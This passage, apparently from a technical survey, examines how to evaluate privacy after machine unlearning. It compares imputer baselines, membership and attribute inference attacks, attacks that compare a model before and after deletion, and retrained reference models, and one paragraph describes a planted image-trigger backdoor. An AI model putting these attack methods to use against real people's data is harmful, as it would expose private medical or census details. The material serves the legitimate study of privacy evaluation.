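Nobody can compute $\Pr[t \mid v, M]$ exactly for a neural network, so real attacks approximate it. Suppose a model predicts which operation a hospital patient had. The attacker knows the operation, $y$, and wants the patient's ethnicity. Let $c_t$ be the model's confidence in $y$ when the attacker enters ethnicity $t$. Jayaraman and Evans combined this confidence with the imputer's probability, so that the attacker picks

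$$\arg\max_t \; \Pr[t \mid v] \, c_t.$$

Almost all of this combined attack's success came from the imputer. On Texas hospital records, the attack got the ethnicity right 74 per cent of the time and the imputer alone 72 per cent. Confidence alone was right 64 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing "non-Hispanic" for everybody. On US census records with seven racial categories, the combined attack was right 83 per cent of the time, the imputer 82 per cent and confidence alone 6 per cent.

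*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two attackers to define memorisation. A model has memorised a record if someone with the model can predict $t$ from $v$ but the imputer's most probable value is wrong. In the paper's example, $v$ is a patch of water in a photograph and $t$ is a black swan. If every patch of water had a black swan next to it, the imputer would predict the swan too, and a correct answer from the model would not be evidence of memorisation. This yes-or-no test misses some records. If the imputer gives the right value a probability of 0.51 and the attacker with the model gives it 0.99, the record does not count as memorised, even though the imputer gap is almost one bit.

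### Experiments on hospital and census records

Jayaraman and Evans assembled two datasets for their comparison. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has 1,676,013 records from a 2019 US census survey, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset. Their imputer was a second neural network, trained on 5,000, 500 or 50 other records to predict the hidden attribute.

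They then took 10,000 of the hospital model's training records and had each attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. Their score was precision, the share of those 100 who really were Hispanic. About 28 per cent of the patients were, so random picks would score 0.28. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

| | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
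| Imputer | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker can look inside the network. The white-box attack uses the known records to find the ten neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with being Hispanic, then ranks patients by those neurons' activity. In the table, both attacks use a decision tree to combine the signal from the model with the imputer's output. Without the imputer, the black-box attack scored 0.28 for every amount of data, no better than chance, and the white-box attack scored 0.49, 0.52 and 0.47.

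With 5,000 known records, the three attackers performed about equally well. With 50, the imputer did slightly worse than random picks, while the white-box attacker was correct about half the time. The imputer also did worse when its records came from the wrong hospitals. When Jayaraman and Evans took the 5,000 records from the 266 hospitals with the fewest patients, where only about a fifth of patients were Hispanic, the imputer's precision dropped from 0.62 to 0.44. An attack using only the model's neurons still had a precision of 0.49.

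These precisions do not convert directly into an imputer gap in bits, because each attacker picks a different set of 100 patients, but they show how quickly the advantage of having the model grows as the attacker's other knowledge shrinks.

### Why the model helps a poorly informed attacker more

A model trained on 50,000 patients contains information about how ethnicity relates to age, diagnosis and hospital charges. An attacker with 5,000 records can learn most of this from those records, but an attacker with only 50 has to get it from the model.

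A simple bound makes this precise. Let $B$ be the attacker's own data and $\theta$ the unknown population distribution. Assume that records are independent once $\theta$ is fixed, and that the clinic has retrained its model without the target's record. Then the average gain from having the model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E} \log_2 \frac{\Pr[t \mid v, B, M]}{\Pr[t \mid v, B]} \;\le\; H(t \mid v, B) - H(t \mid v, \theta),$$

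where $H$ is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits. The right-hand side is what the attacker could still gain by learning the whole distribution. It can only shrink as $B$ grows.

In the earlier example, the share of similar women with heart failure was either 20 or 80 per cent, with equal probability. An attacker with no data of their own could gain 0.28 bits by learning which share was correct. The possible gain falls to 0.18 bits if the attacker has the record of one similar woman, to 0.05 bits with five such records, and to about 0.01 bits with ten.

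Jayaraman and Evans tested whether their white-box attack worked through the distribution in this way or extracted individual training records. They looked for Hispanic patients whom the imputer considered unlikely to be Hispanic (a probability below 0.3) but whom the white-box attack scored above 0.9. About 39 patients per run met both conditions. After they removed these patients and retrained the model, about 23 of them still met both conditions, and about 11 other patients met them for the first time. An unlearning procedure that reproduced retraining perfectly would therefore have left most of the removed patients exposed.

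Differential privacy did not help either. Training with $\varepsilon = 1$ cut the hospital model's accuracy on its training data from 61 to 30 per cent, but the neurons' precision stayed at 0.49 with 5,000 known records. Their precision was 0.48 for patients outside the training data, so being in that data made almost no difference. Jayaraman's summary of the work, *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, concludes that this leak matters when the distribution itself is private.

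If the target's record is still in the training data, a model can also help an attacker who knows the distribution completely. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) studies an attacker who designs the distribution. The attacker draws a set of $n^2/\delta$ candidate records, and the learner trains on $n$ records drawn at random from that set. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, there are 100 million candidates. Without the model, the attacker can only pick a candidate at random, and that candidate has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the training data. With the model, the attacker runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps those that pass.

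Levi and Dagan proved that if the test's false-positive rate is of order $\delta^2/n^2$, here about one in ten billion, then with probability $1 - O(\delta)$ every record the attacker keeps is a training record. They also proved that in stochastic convex optimisation, a standard setting in learning theory, every learner that is accurate on all distributions can be attacked this way on some distribution. The candidates are independent draws, so this attacker would learn nothing about one of these records from a model retrained without it.

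### Ideal and practical imputers

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, distinguish two kinds of imputer by their auxiliary data. An ideal imputer has data from the same distribution as the training data, including within every subgroup. A practical imputer has data that differ from that distribution in some way, and they consider this the only realistic case for an outsider.

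They compared both with two black-box attacks, neither of which needs auxiliary data. The confidence attack uses the model's confidence scores, and the label-only attack uses just its predicted labels. Besides Census19 and Texas-100X, they used Adult, an older and smaller census dataset. The percentages of correct guesses over all records were:

| Dataset and hidden value | Ideal imputer | Practical imputer | Confidence attack | Label-only attack |
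|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, marital status | 65.4 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Texas-100X, sex | 59.3 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Adult, marital status | 74.5 | 65.1 | 70.0 | 70.6 |

On Adult, whether the attacks do better than the imputer depends on which imputer is used. Both attacks beat the practical imputer by about five percentage points and lose to the ideal one by about four.

Kabir and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the imputer's data. In the Adult training data, one of the two marital statuses made up 52 per cent of the records. When they reduced its share in the imputer's data to 20 or 10 per cent, the imputer did worse than both attacks, whether it had 100 records or 5,000. In another test, the imputer's data had the right correlation between marital status and income overall, but the wrong correlation within each occupation. That imputer did worse than both attacks in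 three of the five occupations where the true correlation was strongest.

They conclude that a practical imputer is the right baseline for judging an attack, because it shows whether the model helps a realistic outsider. An ideal imputer is a benchmark for how much the model leaks beyond what the population distribution already implies.

Even their ideal imputer learns from a finite sample, so an attack can beat it without extracting anything about individuals. Their most striking results come from attacks on selected groups. In the most exposed tenth of Adult, both attacks reached about 87 per cent, compared with 78 for the ideal imputer and 69 for the practical one. The attacks may have succeeded there because the model had learned the pattern within these groups better than the imputer had.

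Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, found evidence for this explanation. For each record, they calculated what share of similar training records had the same hidden value. If that share was higher than in the dataset as a whole, they predicted that an attack on the record would succeed. For the label-only attack, this prediction was right for at least 97.8 per cent of records on all three datasets. They then changed the data around 100 Census19 records so that half of each person's neighbours were married and half were single, and trained a new model for each. The two attacks found the right marital status for 51 and 49 of the 100 people, about as many as random guessing would. The attacks had relied on the same pattern in other people's records that an imputer uses.

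A model may add leakage even if the attacks tried on it do no better than an imputer, because another attack might do better. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, who also propose a defence, argue that such a model adds no leakage. But in their own results, when the hidden value was race, the confidence attack on an undefended Census19 model was right 51.3 per cent of the time, the imputer 67.6 per cent and the label-only attack 71.6 per cent. An evaluator who had tried only the confidence attack would therefore have wrongly declared the model safe.

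### How the baseline changes for one patient

Four choices determine an imputer: its population data, the target's known attributes, any correlated records, and its computing power. Suppose the clinic's unlearned model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the patient having heart failure, and an acquaintance accepts that estimate. The imputer gap then depends only on the imputer.

If the imputer has only a national figure, that 10 per cent of hospital patients have heart failure, the gap is 3 bits. This clinic's patients are older, and 20 per cent of them have heart failure. If the imputer has this figure instead, the gap falls to 2 bits.

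Known attributes can change the baseline even more. Suppose breathlessness is four times as common among the clinic's patients with heart failure as among its other patients. Learning that the patient is breathless then raises the odds of heart failure from 1:4 to 1:1. If the imputer also knows that she takes a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, and this is three times as common with heart failure, the odds rise to 3:1. (Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the clues are independent once the diagnosis is fixed.)

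A relative's record can add information. If the patient's sister has an inherited heart muscle disease, and this doubles the patient's odds, they rise from 3:1 to 6:1.

The formula $\Pr[t \mid v]$ sets no limit on the imputer's computing power, which affects what the imputer can predict. If somebody has published an encrypted copy of the patient's full medical record, an imputer with unlimited computing power could try every key until a readable record appeared, and find the diagnosis in it. For any real imputer, the encrypted copy is useless. Ordinary differences in computing power also matter, because a large language model can extract more from a doctor's notes than a keyword table can.

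| What the imputer has | Probability of heart failure | Imputer gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| National hospital figure | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Clinic's own figure | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| … and breathlessness | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| … and diuretic | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| … and sister's disease | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| … and encrypted record, with unlimited computing power | 1.00 | −0.32 |

The same answer from the same model thus seems to reveal either 3 bits or nothing. The last two gaps are negative because the acquaintance ignores clues that the imputer uses. An attacker who combined those clues with the model's answer would do at least as well as the imputer on average.

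A fair comparison therefore gives both attackers the same clues. In Jayaraman and Evans's formulas, the black-box attacker uses the patient's operation $y$, but the imputer does not. Kabir and colleagues do include the equivalent label in their imputers' data.

### Estimating the baseline

Nobody knows the true $\Pr[t \mid v]$, so an evaluator has to fit a predictor to records outside the forget set and score it on the forgotten ones. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's value from the most similar people in an auxiliary dataset. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) trains a second model on separate data, with the same architecture and settings as the target, so that only the training data differ. Training a second large image model takes a lot of compute, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues instead train an ordinary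 classifier to predict the object in a photograph from its background. The two methods gave similar overall rates of memorisation. Standard tools for filling in missing data also work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that reconstruct hidden attributes from synthetic data, observes that any better imputer is also a better attack.

The evaluator's imputer and attack both fall short of the ideal, and these shortcomings distort the result in opposite directions. Let $G$ be the true average imputer gap, and let $q_I$ and $q_A$ be the probabilities that the fitted imputer and the attack give to the true value. If the forgotten people are typical of the population, then

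$$\mathbb{E} \log_2 \frac{q_A}{q_I} = G + L_I - L_A,$$

where $L_I$ and $L_A$ are the average numbers of bits that the imputer and the attack lose by not using the correct probabilities. Neither loss can be negative. A weak imputer has a large $L_I$ and makes the model look leaky, whereas a weak attack has a large $L_A$ and makes it look safe.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) illustrates the effect of a weak imputer with a dataset of professions in which 98 per cent of construction workers are men. An attack that answers "male" for every construction worker is right 98 per cent of the time. An imputer that uses profession does equally well, but one that ignores it is right only half the time, which makes the attack look alarming. Ignoring profession loses an average of 0.86 bits of information about each construction worker's sex, all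 of which would look like leakage.

A real case comes from a 2014 study by Fredrikson and colleagues of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An attack that used the model to infer a hidden attribute of patients improved precision by 22 per cent over a baseline that used only the attribute's overall frequencies, and by 3 per cent over the same attack on patients outside the training data. The second baseline uses the model, so it does not measure the imputer gap. Membership inference has a similar problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple guesses made without the model could reliably tell training data from other data in common tests, because the two groups came from different distributions.

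Jayaraman and Evans's imputer was sometimes weak. At finding Asian people in Census19, it scored 0.91 with 5,000 known records, 0.25 with 500 and 0.55 with 50. More data cannot make the best possible imputer worse on average, because it could ignore the extra records. The drop at 500 must therefore come largely from how the network learned, so the gap between the imputer's 0.25 and the white-box attack's 0.82 at that size is larger than what the model adds.

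Trying several kinds of imputer reduces this risk. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, studied how to estimate the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any guesser could achieve. For an imputer, this is

$$R^* = 1 - \mathbb{E}_v \max_t \Pr[t \mid v].$$

Some methods, including certain nearest-neighbour rules, converge to the Bayes risk for every distribution as the data grow, but no method converges fastest for all distributions. On one simulated system, a nearest-neighbour rule needed 333 examples, while a method that counts frequencies needed 35,016. On another, designed to mislead nearest-neighbour rules, counting needed fewer examples than the nearest-neighbour rule, 22,908 compared with 29,863. Cherubin and colleagues attribute the lack of a universally fastest method to Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem about learning algorithms, which is separate from Kifer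 and Machanavajjhala's theorem. An evaluator can keep the imputer that scores best on held-out records, since any fitted imputer scores below the ideal one on average.

An imputer can also be too strong for its purpose. Francis and Wagner predict each person's value from all the original data except that person's record, so their predictor is in effect an imputer with the retained data. If the data include a near-copy of the record, such as that of the other holder of a joint bank account, the predictor may copy its value. In simulations with up to ten copies of each record, the copies substantially raised the precision of a standard predictor. Settings that prevent overfitting removed most of this effect for one or two copies, but lowered precision by about 10 per cent when there were no copies. Whether the imputer should have such records depends on whether the attacker could have them.

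Sampling error also makes an imputer's measured precision uncertain. If 62 of its 100 picks are right, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.71. By default, Francis and Wagner's software keeps testing people until the interval is no wider than 0.1, which takes about 360 predictions at a precision of 0.62.

Even a precise average can hide a small group at high risk. Francis and Wagner recount how the US Census Bureau tested an attack that inferred people's race and ethnicity from its published 2010 tables. In 2021, John Abowd of the bureau argued that the attack showed a serious vulnerability. Francis then showed that it was more accurate to assume everybody belonged to the largest racial or ethnic group on their census block. In 2023, Abowd and colleagues set aside the people for whom this guess was right. Among the rest, they could predict race and ethnicity with 95 per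 cent precision for a group that made up 0.3 per cent of the population.

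## Comparing with the original model and with a retrained one

An imputer needs no trained model, but the other two baselines are trained models. The original model already exists when a patient asks the clinic to forget her, so comparing with it takes almost no extra work. Comparing with a retrained model requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid, and because training is random, an evaluator needs several retrained models.

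### Distance from the original model

An evaluator can measure how far the unlearned model is from the original by comparing their weights or their predictions. Suppose the clinic adds large random numbers to every weight. The model then gives nonsense diagnoses for everyone, and by either measure it is very far from the original. Correct unlearning would have produced a working model that differs from the original only by the effect of one patient's record.

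Real unlearning procedures can also do this kind of damage. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) applied six procedures to models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, using three learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the weights). Of the 234 unlearned models, 64 got fewer than 70 per cent of the retained questions right, although every original model had got at least 92 per cent right.

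The worst case came from a procedure that trains the model on wrong answers to the forgotten questions. On one benchmark, the original model had an accuracy of 0.99 on the forget set and 0.95 on the retained data, and a retrained model had 0.81 and 0.96. At the highest learning rate, the unlearned model's two accuracies added up to only about 0.28. If distance is the sum of the differences in both accuracies, this model was the farthest from the original, at 1.66, but also the farthest from the retrained model, at 1.49.

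Distances between weights are even harder to interpret. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, point out that two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, for instance if they have the same neurons in a different order. Two training runs on identical data can also produce very different weights. A large distance may therefore mean nothing, and there is no obvious threshold for counting a distance as small.

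The original model is more useful as a check on whether unlearning was better than doing nothing. If the unlearned model is farther from the retrained model than the original was, the clinic would have done better to leave the original alone. Khan and colleagues applied this check to the 170 models that still worked and found that 132 were closer than the original to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 were farther from it in internal activations. The activation result may partly reflect the size of the edits, since almost any large edit moves activations. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) reports a similar mismatch. After unlearning 100 classes, an image classifier made predictions close to a retrained model's, but its internal features stayed closer to the original's.

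### What an attacker learns from both models

An attacker can also use the original model. Suppose the clinic publishes the total cost of treating its heart patients, $41,286,400. A patient asks the clinic to delete her data, and it recomputes the total without her and publishes $41,274,000. The second figure is what the clinic would have published if she had never been a patient. But anyone who kept the first figure can subtract the second from it and learn that her treatment cost $12,400. If the clinic removes two patients at once, the subtraction gives only the sum of their costs.

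The same subtraction works on some models. In ridge regression, the weights $W$ solve a system of equations $GW = B$, in which $G$ and $B$ are the two sums that exact deletion updates. ($G$ also includes a fixed term that keeps the weights small.) If the clinic deletes one record with features $\phi$ and label $t$, the new weights $W'$ satisfy

$$W' - W = G'^{-1}\phi\,(\phi^\top W - t^\top),$$

where $G'$ is the first sum without the record. The bracket is the old model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying both sides by $\phi^\top$ gives the new model's error on the same record:

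$$\phi^\top W' - t^\top = (1 + h)(\phi^\top W - t^\top), \qquad h = \phi^\top G'^{-1}\phi > 0.$$

Deleting a record therefore always increases the model's error on it, unless the error was zero. An attacker with a list of candidate records can run each one through both models and look for unusually large increases in error.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how well such an attack works in their December 2026 experiments on exact deletion. They fitted 256 small, deliberately overfitted ridge models and deleted a random tenth of each model's data. They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data, so 0.5 is chance. The attack did no better than chance against the new model alone, just as it did against full retraining. With both the old and new models, the AUC was 0.953 for a batch of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single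 deletion. In a batch, the other 249 deletions also change the model and partly hide each record's effect.

An attack with a high AUC may still identify only some of the deleted records with confidence. For batches of 250, the attack found 11 to 36 per cent of the deleted records while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. That is 110 to 360 times as many as random guessing would find at the same error rate.

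*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of attack. The attacker queries both models about a person and feeds the two sets of probabilities to a classifier, which was trained on imitation models from which the attacker had deleted known records. The attack worked even when the model owner had retrained from scratch. On a decision tree that generalised well, ordinary membership inference had an AUC close to 0.5, so people were fairly safe before they asked for deletion, but the attack with both models reached 0.89. For 85 per cent of the deleted records, using both models made the attacker more confident that the record had been in the training data than using the original model alone.

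Revealing less of a model's output protects against the attack in some cases. Chen and colleagues found that their attack still worked if the model revealed only its highest probability, but not if it revealed only the predicted label. Differential privacy also stopped it. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, revealing only labels brought the attack close to chance on an image dataset with ten classes, but not on one with a hundred.

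How much this matters depends on whether anyone outside the clinic had access to the original model. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker sees only the final model, and considers this more realistic. That is plausible if the clinic unlearns the record before releasing anything. But if the model has been online for a year, anyone may have saved its answers. The retraining gap does not capture this danger, because it compares an attacker who has only the unlearned model with one who has only the retrained model.

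### Testing one record at a time

Comparisons between an unlearned model and a retrained one usually start with accuracy on the forget set, but models with the same accuracy can still differ greatly. Suppose the retrained model gives two forgotten patients' true diagnoses a probability of 0.65 each, while the unlearned model gives one 0.95 and the other 0.35. The average probability is the same for both models, although unlearning has removed very little of the first patient's influence and too much of the second's. Naderloui and colleagues therefore argue for comparing the models record by record.

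The membership attacks in most unlearning papers have the same weakness, because they apply one rule to every record. For instance, they may count any prediction with a confidence above 0.9 as a sign of training. That confidence is normal for a textbook case of heart failure, whoever was in the training data, but suspicious for a rare disease. Hayes and colleagues instead fit a separate attack to each record:

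1. Draw a dataset that includes the patient's record, train a model on it and unlearn the record.
2. Train another model on the same dataset without her record.
3. Ask both models for the probability $p$ of her true diagnosis, and convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Confident models give probabilities crowded near 1, and log-odds spread them out.
4. Repeat this many times and fit a normal curve to each of the two collections of log-odds.
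5. Ask the model under test for its log-odds $o$, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

If the curve for unlearned models has mean $\mu_U$ and standard deviation $\sigma_U$, and the curve for retrained models has $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$, the attacker's probability that the clinic once trained on her record is

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_R,\sigma_R^2)}.$$

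Suppose unlearned models have average log-odds of 2 for her diagnosis, retrained models have 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The clinic's model gives her diagnosis a probability of 0.85, which is 1.73 in log-odds. At that value, the curve for unlearned models is about 2.6 times as high as the curve for retrained models, so the attacker is 72 per cent sure that her record was in the training data. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the curves would coincide and the attacker would stay at 50 per cent.

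Hayes and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs. They then made 40 unlearned versions of each classifier, each forgetting 200 photographs of one class. They used half of the resulting 10,240 models to fit the curves, with 128 models per curve. Before unlearning, both the per-record attack and a conventional one were right more than 85 per cent of the time. Against the two best unlearning procedures, the conventional attack fell below 60 per cent, while the per-record attack stayed above 70. An evaluator using only the conventional attack would have underestimated the attacker's advantage over guessing by a factor of two or three. The two attacks ranked the procedures in a similar order, so the conventional attack, which takes less computation, may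 still be good enough for choosing between them. In the same experiments, unlearning made many retained photographs easier to identify.

They also tested a language model fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 special ones, which included random strings and invented private facts such as a named person's salary. After unlearning, the per-record attack was still right at least 80 per cent of the time on everything except the random strings. For the strings, two passes of unlearning almost hid which ones had been in the data. By the tenth pass, the attack was as accurate as before unlearning, because over-erasure had made the model assign the forgotten strings a far lower probability than a model never trained on them would.

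Naderloui and colleagues object that this test mixes two questions, because it compares models that unlearned the record with models that never trained on it and never went through unlearning. An outsider who attacks the clinic's model knows that it has been through unlearning, whether or not this patient was in the forget set, so the right comparison is with a model from which the clinic unlearned other people's records. Unlearning often shifts a model's predictions for everyone, so the model may differ clearly from a retrained one even when an outsider cannot tell which patients it forgot.

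They measured both quantities on records that the original model had strongly memorised, which they hid in an otherwise random forget set. One of the procedures they tested was gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forgotten records. On two image datasets, their attack on the unlearned model alone found at least 20 per cent of the memorised records at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. On short sequences from Wikipedia articles, it found up to 54 per cent. These figures are for the most exposed records, and a typical forgotten record is safer.

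### The unlearning sample inference game

A membership attack can appear to succeed even against a retrained model. Khan and colleagues scored a simple attack from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation of forgotten and unseen questions. For one of their models, the attack scored 0.01 against the original and 0.19 against the retrained version. The retrained model had never seen the forgotten questions, so its higher score probably arose because they happened to differ from the unseen ones, for instance by being slightly easier.

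Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, designed a game that cancels out such differences. An evaluator divides a dataset at random into retained data $R$, a forget set $F$ and a test set $T$ of the same size as $F$. The model owner trains on $R$ and $F$ together and then unlearns $F$. The attacker receives the unlearned model and some records, either all from $F$ or all from $T$, and has to say which set they came from. The attacker does not know how the evaluator divided the data.

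The evaluator repeats this for every possible division $s$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ of divisions with these sizes. If $a_s(F)$ is the probability that the attacker answers "forgotten" when the records come from $F$, and $a_s(T)$ is the same probability for $T$, the attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\left|\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} a_s(F) - \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} a_s(T)\right|.$$

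An unlearning procedure's quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best efficient attacker.

Every attacker's advantage against a retrained model is exactly zero. Suppose a patient, Ann, is in the forget set and another, Ben, is in the test set, and a second division swaps them but keeps $R$ the same. The retrained model has the same distribution in both divisions, because the clinic trains it on $R$ alone. Suppose the attacker answers "forgotten" with probability 0.9 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben. The forget-set probability minus the test-set probability is 0.7 in the first division, so the attacker seems to do very well, but it is −0.7 in the second, and the two cancel. Every division can be paired with another in this way, so the sum over all divisions is zero however biased the attacker is.

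With real unlearning, the differences may not cancel, because the model has trained on Ann in one division and on Ben in the other. Any advantage above zero therefore comes from the procedure, not from the choice of records. Tu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the advantage against procedures that satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. Testing every division of a large dataset is infeasible, so they propose a test that uses only a division and its swapped partner.

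A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an advantage of zero, so the evaluator has to measure usefulness separately. The attacker in this game does not have the original model. An attacker who had it could compare the two models, as Chen and colleagues did, and could gain an advantage even against a retrained model.

### Mirror models

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, ask the attacker to tell two models apart instead of two groups of records. Their attacker is much stronger because it chooses the training data, receives the original model and then chooses which records to forget. The model owner produces an unlearned model and a retrained one, which they call the mirror model. The attacker receives both in random order and has to say which is which. An unlearning procedure passes if no efficient attacker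 can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

They tested four procedures on CIFAR-10. The first trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forgotten images. The second reverses the training steps that used those images. The third weakens the parts of the network that matter most for those images, and the fourth makes a calculated correction to the weights and adds noise. For each setting, they ran 128 trials with different random forget sets. Their attacker used either a score from a conventional membership attack or the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ. They computed the divergence between the candidate model's predictions and the original's on copies of the forgotten images with random noise added.

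The attacker was right more than 60 per cent of the time for every size of forget set, and more often for larger ones. When the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images, the attacker was always right. Two errors made the unlearned models identifiable. The first three procedures usually pushed the membership score below the mirror model's, because their designers had treated a lower score as better. The unlearned models' predictions were also much closer to the original model's than the mirror model's were.

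The fourth procedure also shows that a model's distance from the original is weak evidence of unlearning. With 1,000 forgotten images, the attacker identified the procedure's models every time, at all five noise levels tested. But their distance from the original grew with the noise. It matched the mirror model's distance somewhere between noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01, where the second score should stop working. One can therefore get the right distance just by choosing how much noise to add.

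The mirror test is stricter than privacy requires. Brimhall and colleagues proved that if training is random, no deterministic procedure can pass. The attacker has the original model, so they can run the procedure on it and see which of the two models matches the result. If the clinic retrains on the retained data with a fixed, published random seed, the attacker can repeat the retraining and identify the clinic's model. The clinic then fails the test, although its model contains nothing from the forgotten record.

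Passing the mirror test does not guarantee secrecy either. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records, so deleting one gives exactly the model that retraining without it would give, and the procedure passes. Yet anyone who compares the classifier's answers before and after the deletion may be able to tell whose record is missing. The test measures how closely a procedure imitates retraining. It does not penalise this leak, because its attacker chose the forget set and already knows what it contains.

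### How certain is the retrained reference?

Experiments with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, cast some doubt on the assumption behind all these tests that the retrained model is the right target. Because the authors do not exist, a language model can know facts about them only from this training data. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the original model, trained on all the authors, with one retrained without a tenth of them (400 questions). Another language model judged whether each answer revealed a fact meant to be forgotten. The original model's answers did so for 98.25 per cent of direct questions and 15.60 per cent of indirect ones, which leave out the author's name. The retrained model's did so for 23.75 and 3.60 per cent.

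In 95 of 400 direct answers, the retrained model thus revealed facts about authors absent from its training data. One question was about the inspiration an author drew from his home city, Baku. The forgotten answer mentions its rich culture, history and bustling life. The retrained model answered that Baku's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere appear in his works. Anyone could have guessed this from the question and the style of the other answers. Kim and colleagues define a leak as information that one cannot guess from the question alone, so a stricter judge might have counted fewer leaks.

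Kim and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is not enough. Their system checks each answer and rewrites any that contains a forgotten fact. It revealed such facts for only 2.25 per cent of direct questions, far fewer than the retrained model did, but for 4.80 per cent of indirect questions, slightly more than the retrained model. In the Baku example, it replaced the guess with another about nightlife, markets and architecture. Someone who wants certain facts never to appear would prefer the rewritten answers, but they are unnecessary if the aim is for the clinic to act as if it had never had the patient's record.

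Khan and colleagues also use a retrained model as their reference, but write that it "is not a gold-standard oracle". They give three reasons: the retained data may contain information about the forgotten records, the reference depends on one particular way of training, and other models trained on the same retained data would be equally valid.

MMBench, one of the benchmarks Khan and colleagues used, is an example of the first problem. It has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the answer options in another order. Picking the forget set at random from the rows leaves copies of about half the forgotten questions in the retained data, and the retrained model learns the answers from those copies. The team removed the duplicates before running their main experiments.

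An incomplete forget set has the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in 1 per cent of a set of training images, so that the model would give any image with the trigger a label chosen by the attacker. They assumed that the model's owner had found only a tenth of the planted images. After retraining without those, the trigger still worked between 76 and 100 per cent of the time, about as often as in the original model, because the retrained model had learned it from the remaining planted images. Retraining removed the influence of the images the owner had found, but it didn't achieve the owner's aim of removing the trigger.

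The second problem is that "retraining" can mean different things. Many reference models, including the one used by Khan and colleagues, start from a large pretrained model and repeat only the last stage of training. Labels produced during training matter too. In one of their pipelines, Bhattacharjee and colleagues let an early version of the model label 44,000 unlabelled images and then trained on those labels. After a deletion, hundreds of the labels could change in each round. If the clinic retrained without the patient's record but kept the old labels, her record would still have some influence on the new model, because it had helped to produce those labels. A proper retraining has to repeat every step that her record affected, including the choice of settings.

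The third problem is chance. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had all unlearned the same photograph and differed only in the order of their training data. On average, their attack gave a probability above 0.9 that the photograph had been in the training data, but for ten of the models it classified the photograph as never having been there. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model is therefore not enough to settle whether a record has left a trace.

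Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow for this by training several reference models with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices in training. They then check whether the unlearned model's hidden layers and outputs both fall within the range of the references. This check needs care when there are few references. With five retrained models, a sixth that is just as properly retrained has a one in three chance of falling outside their range, because each of the six is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. With ten references, the chance is still 18 per cent.

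Khan and colleagues had only one retrained model for each combination of model and benchmark. Their forget sets contained 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.05 for a difference in accuracy. That is small enough to separate their original and retrained models, which differed by 0.18 to 0.21 in the main experiments, but too large to rank two unlearned models that differ by a few points. The gap between the original and retrained models also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When they reordered the answer options, one original model's accuracy on questions in the forget set fell from 0.99 to 0.88, because much of what that model had memorised was the position of the right answer. The retrained model's accuracy stayed the same.

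### Why zero accuracy is the wrong target

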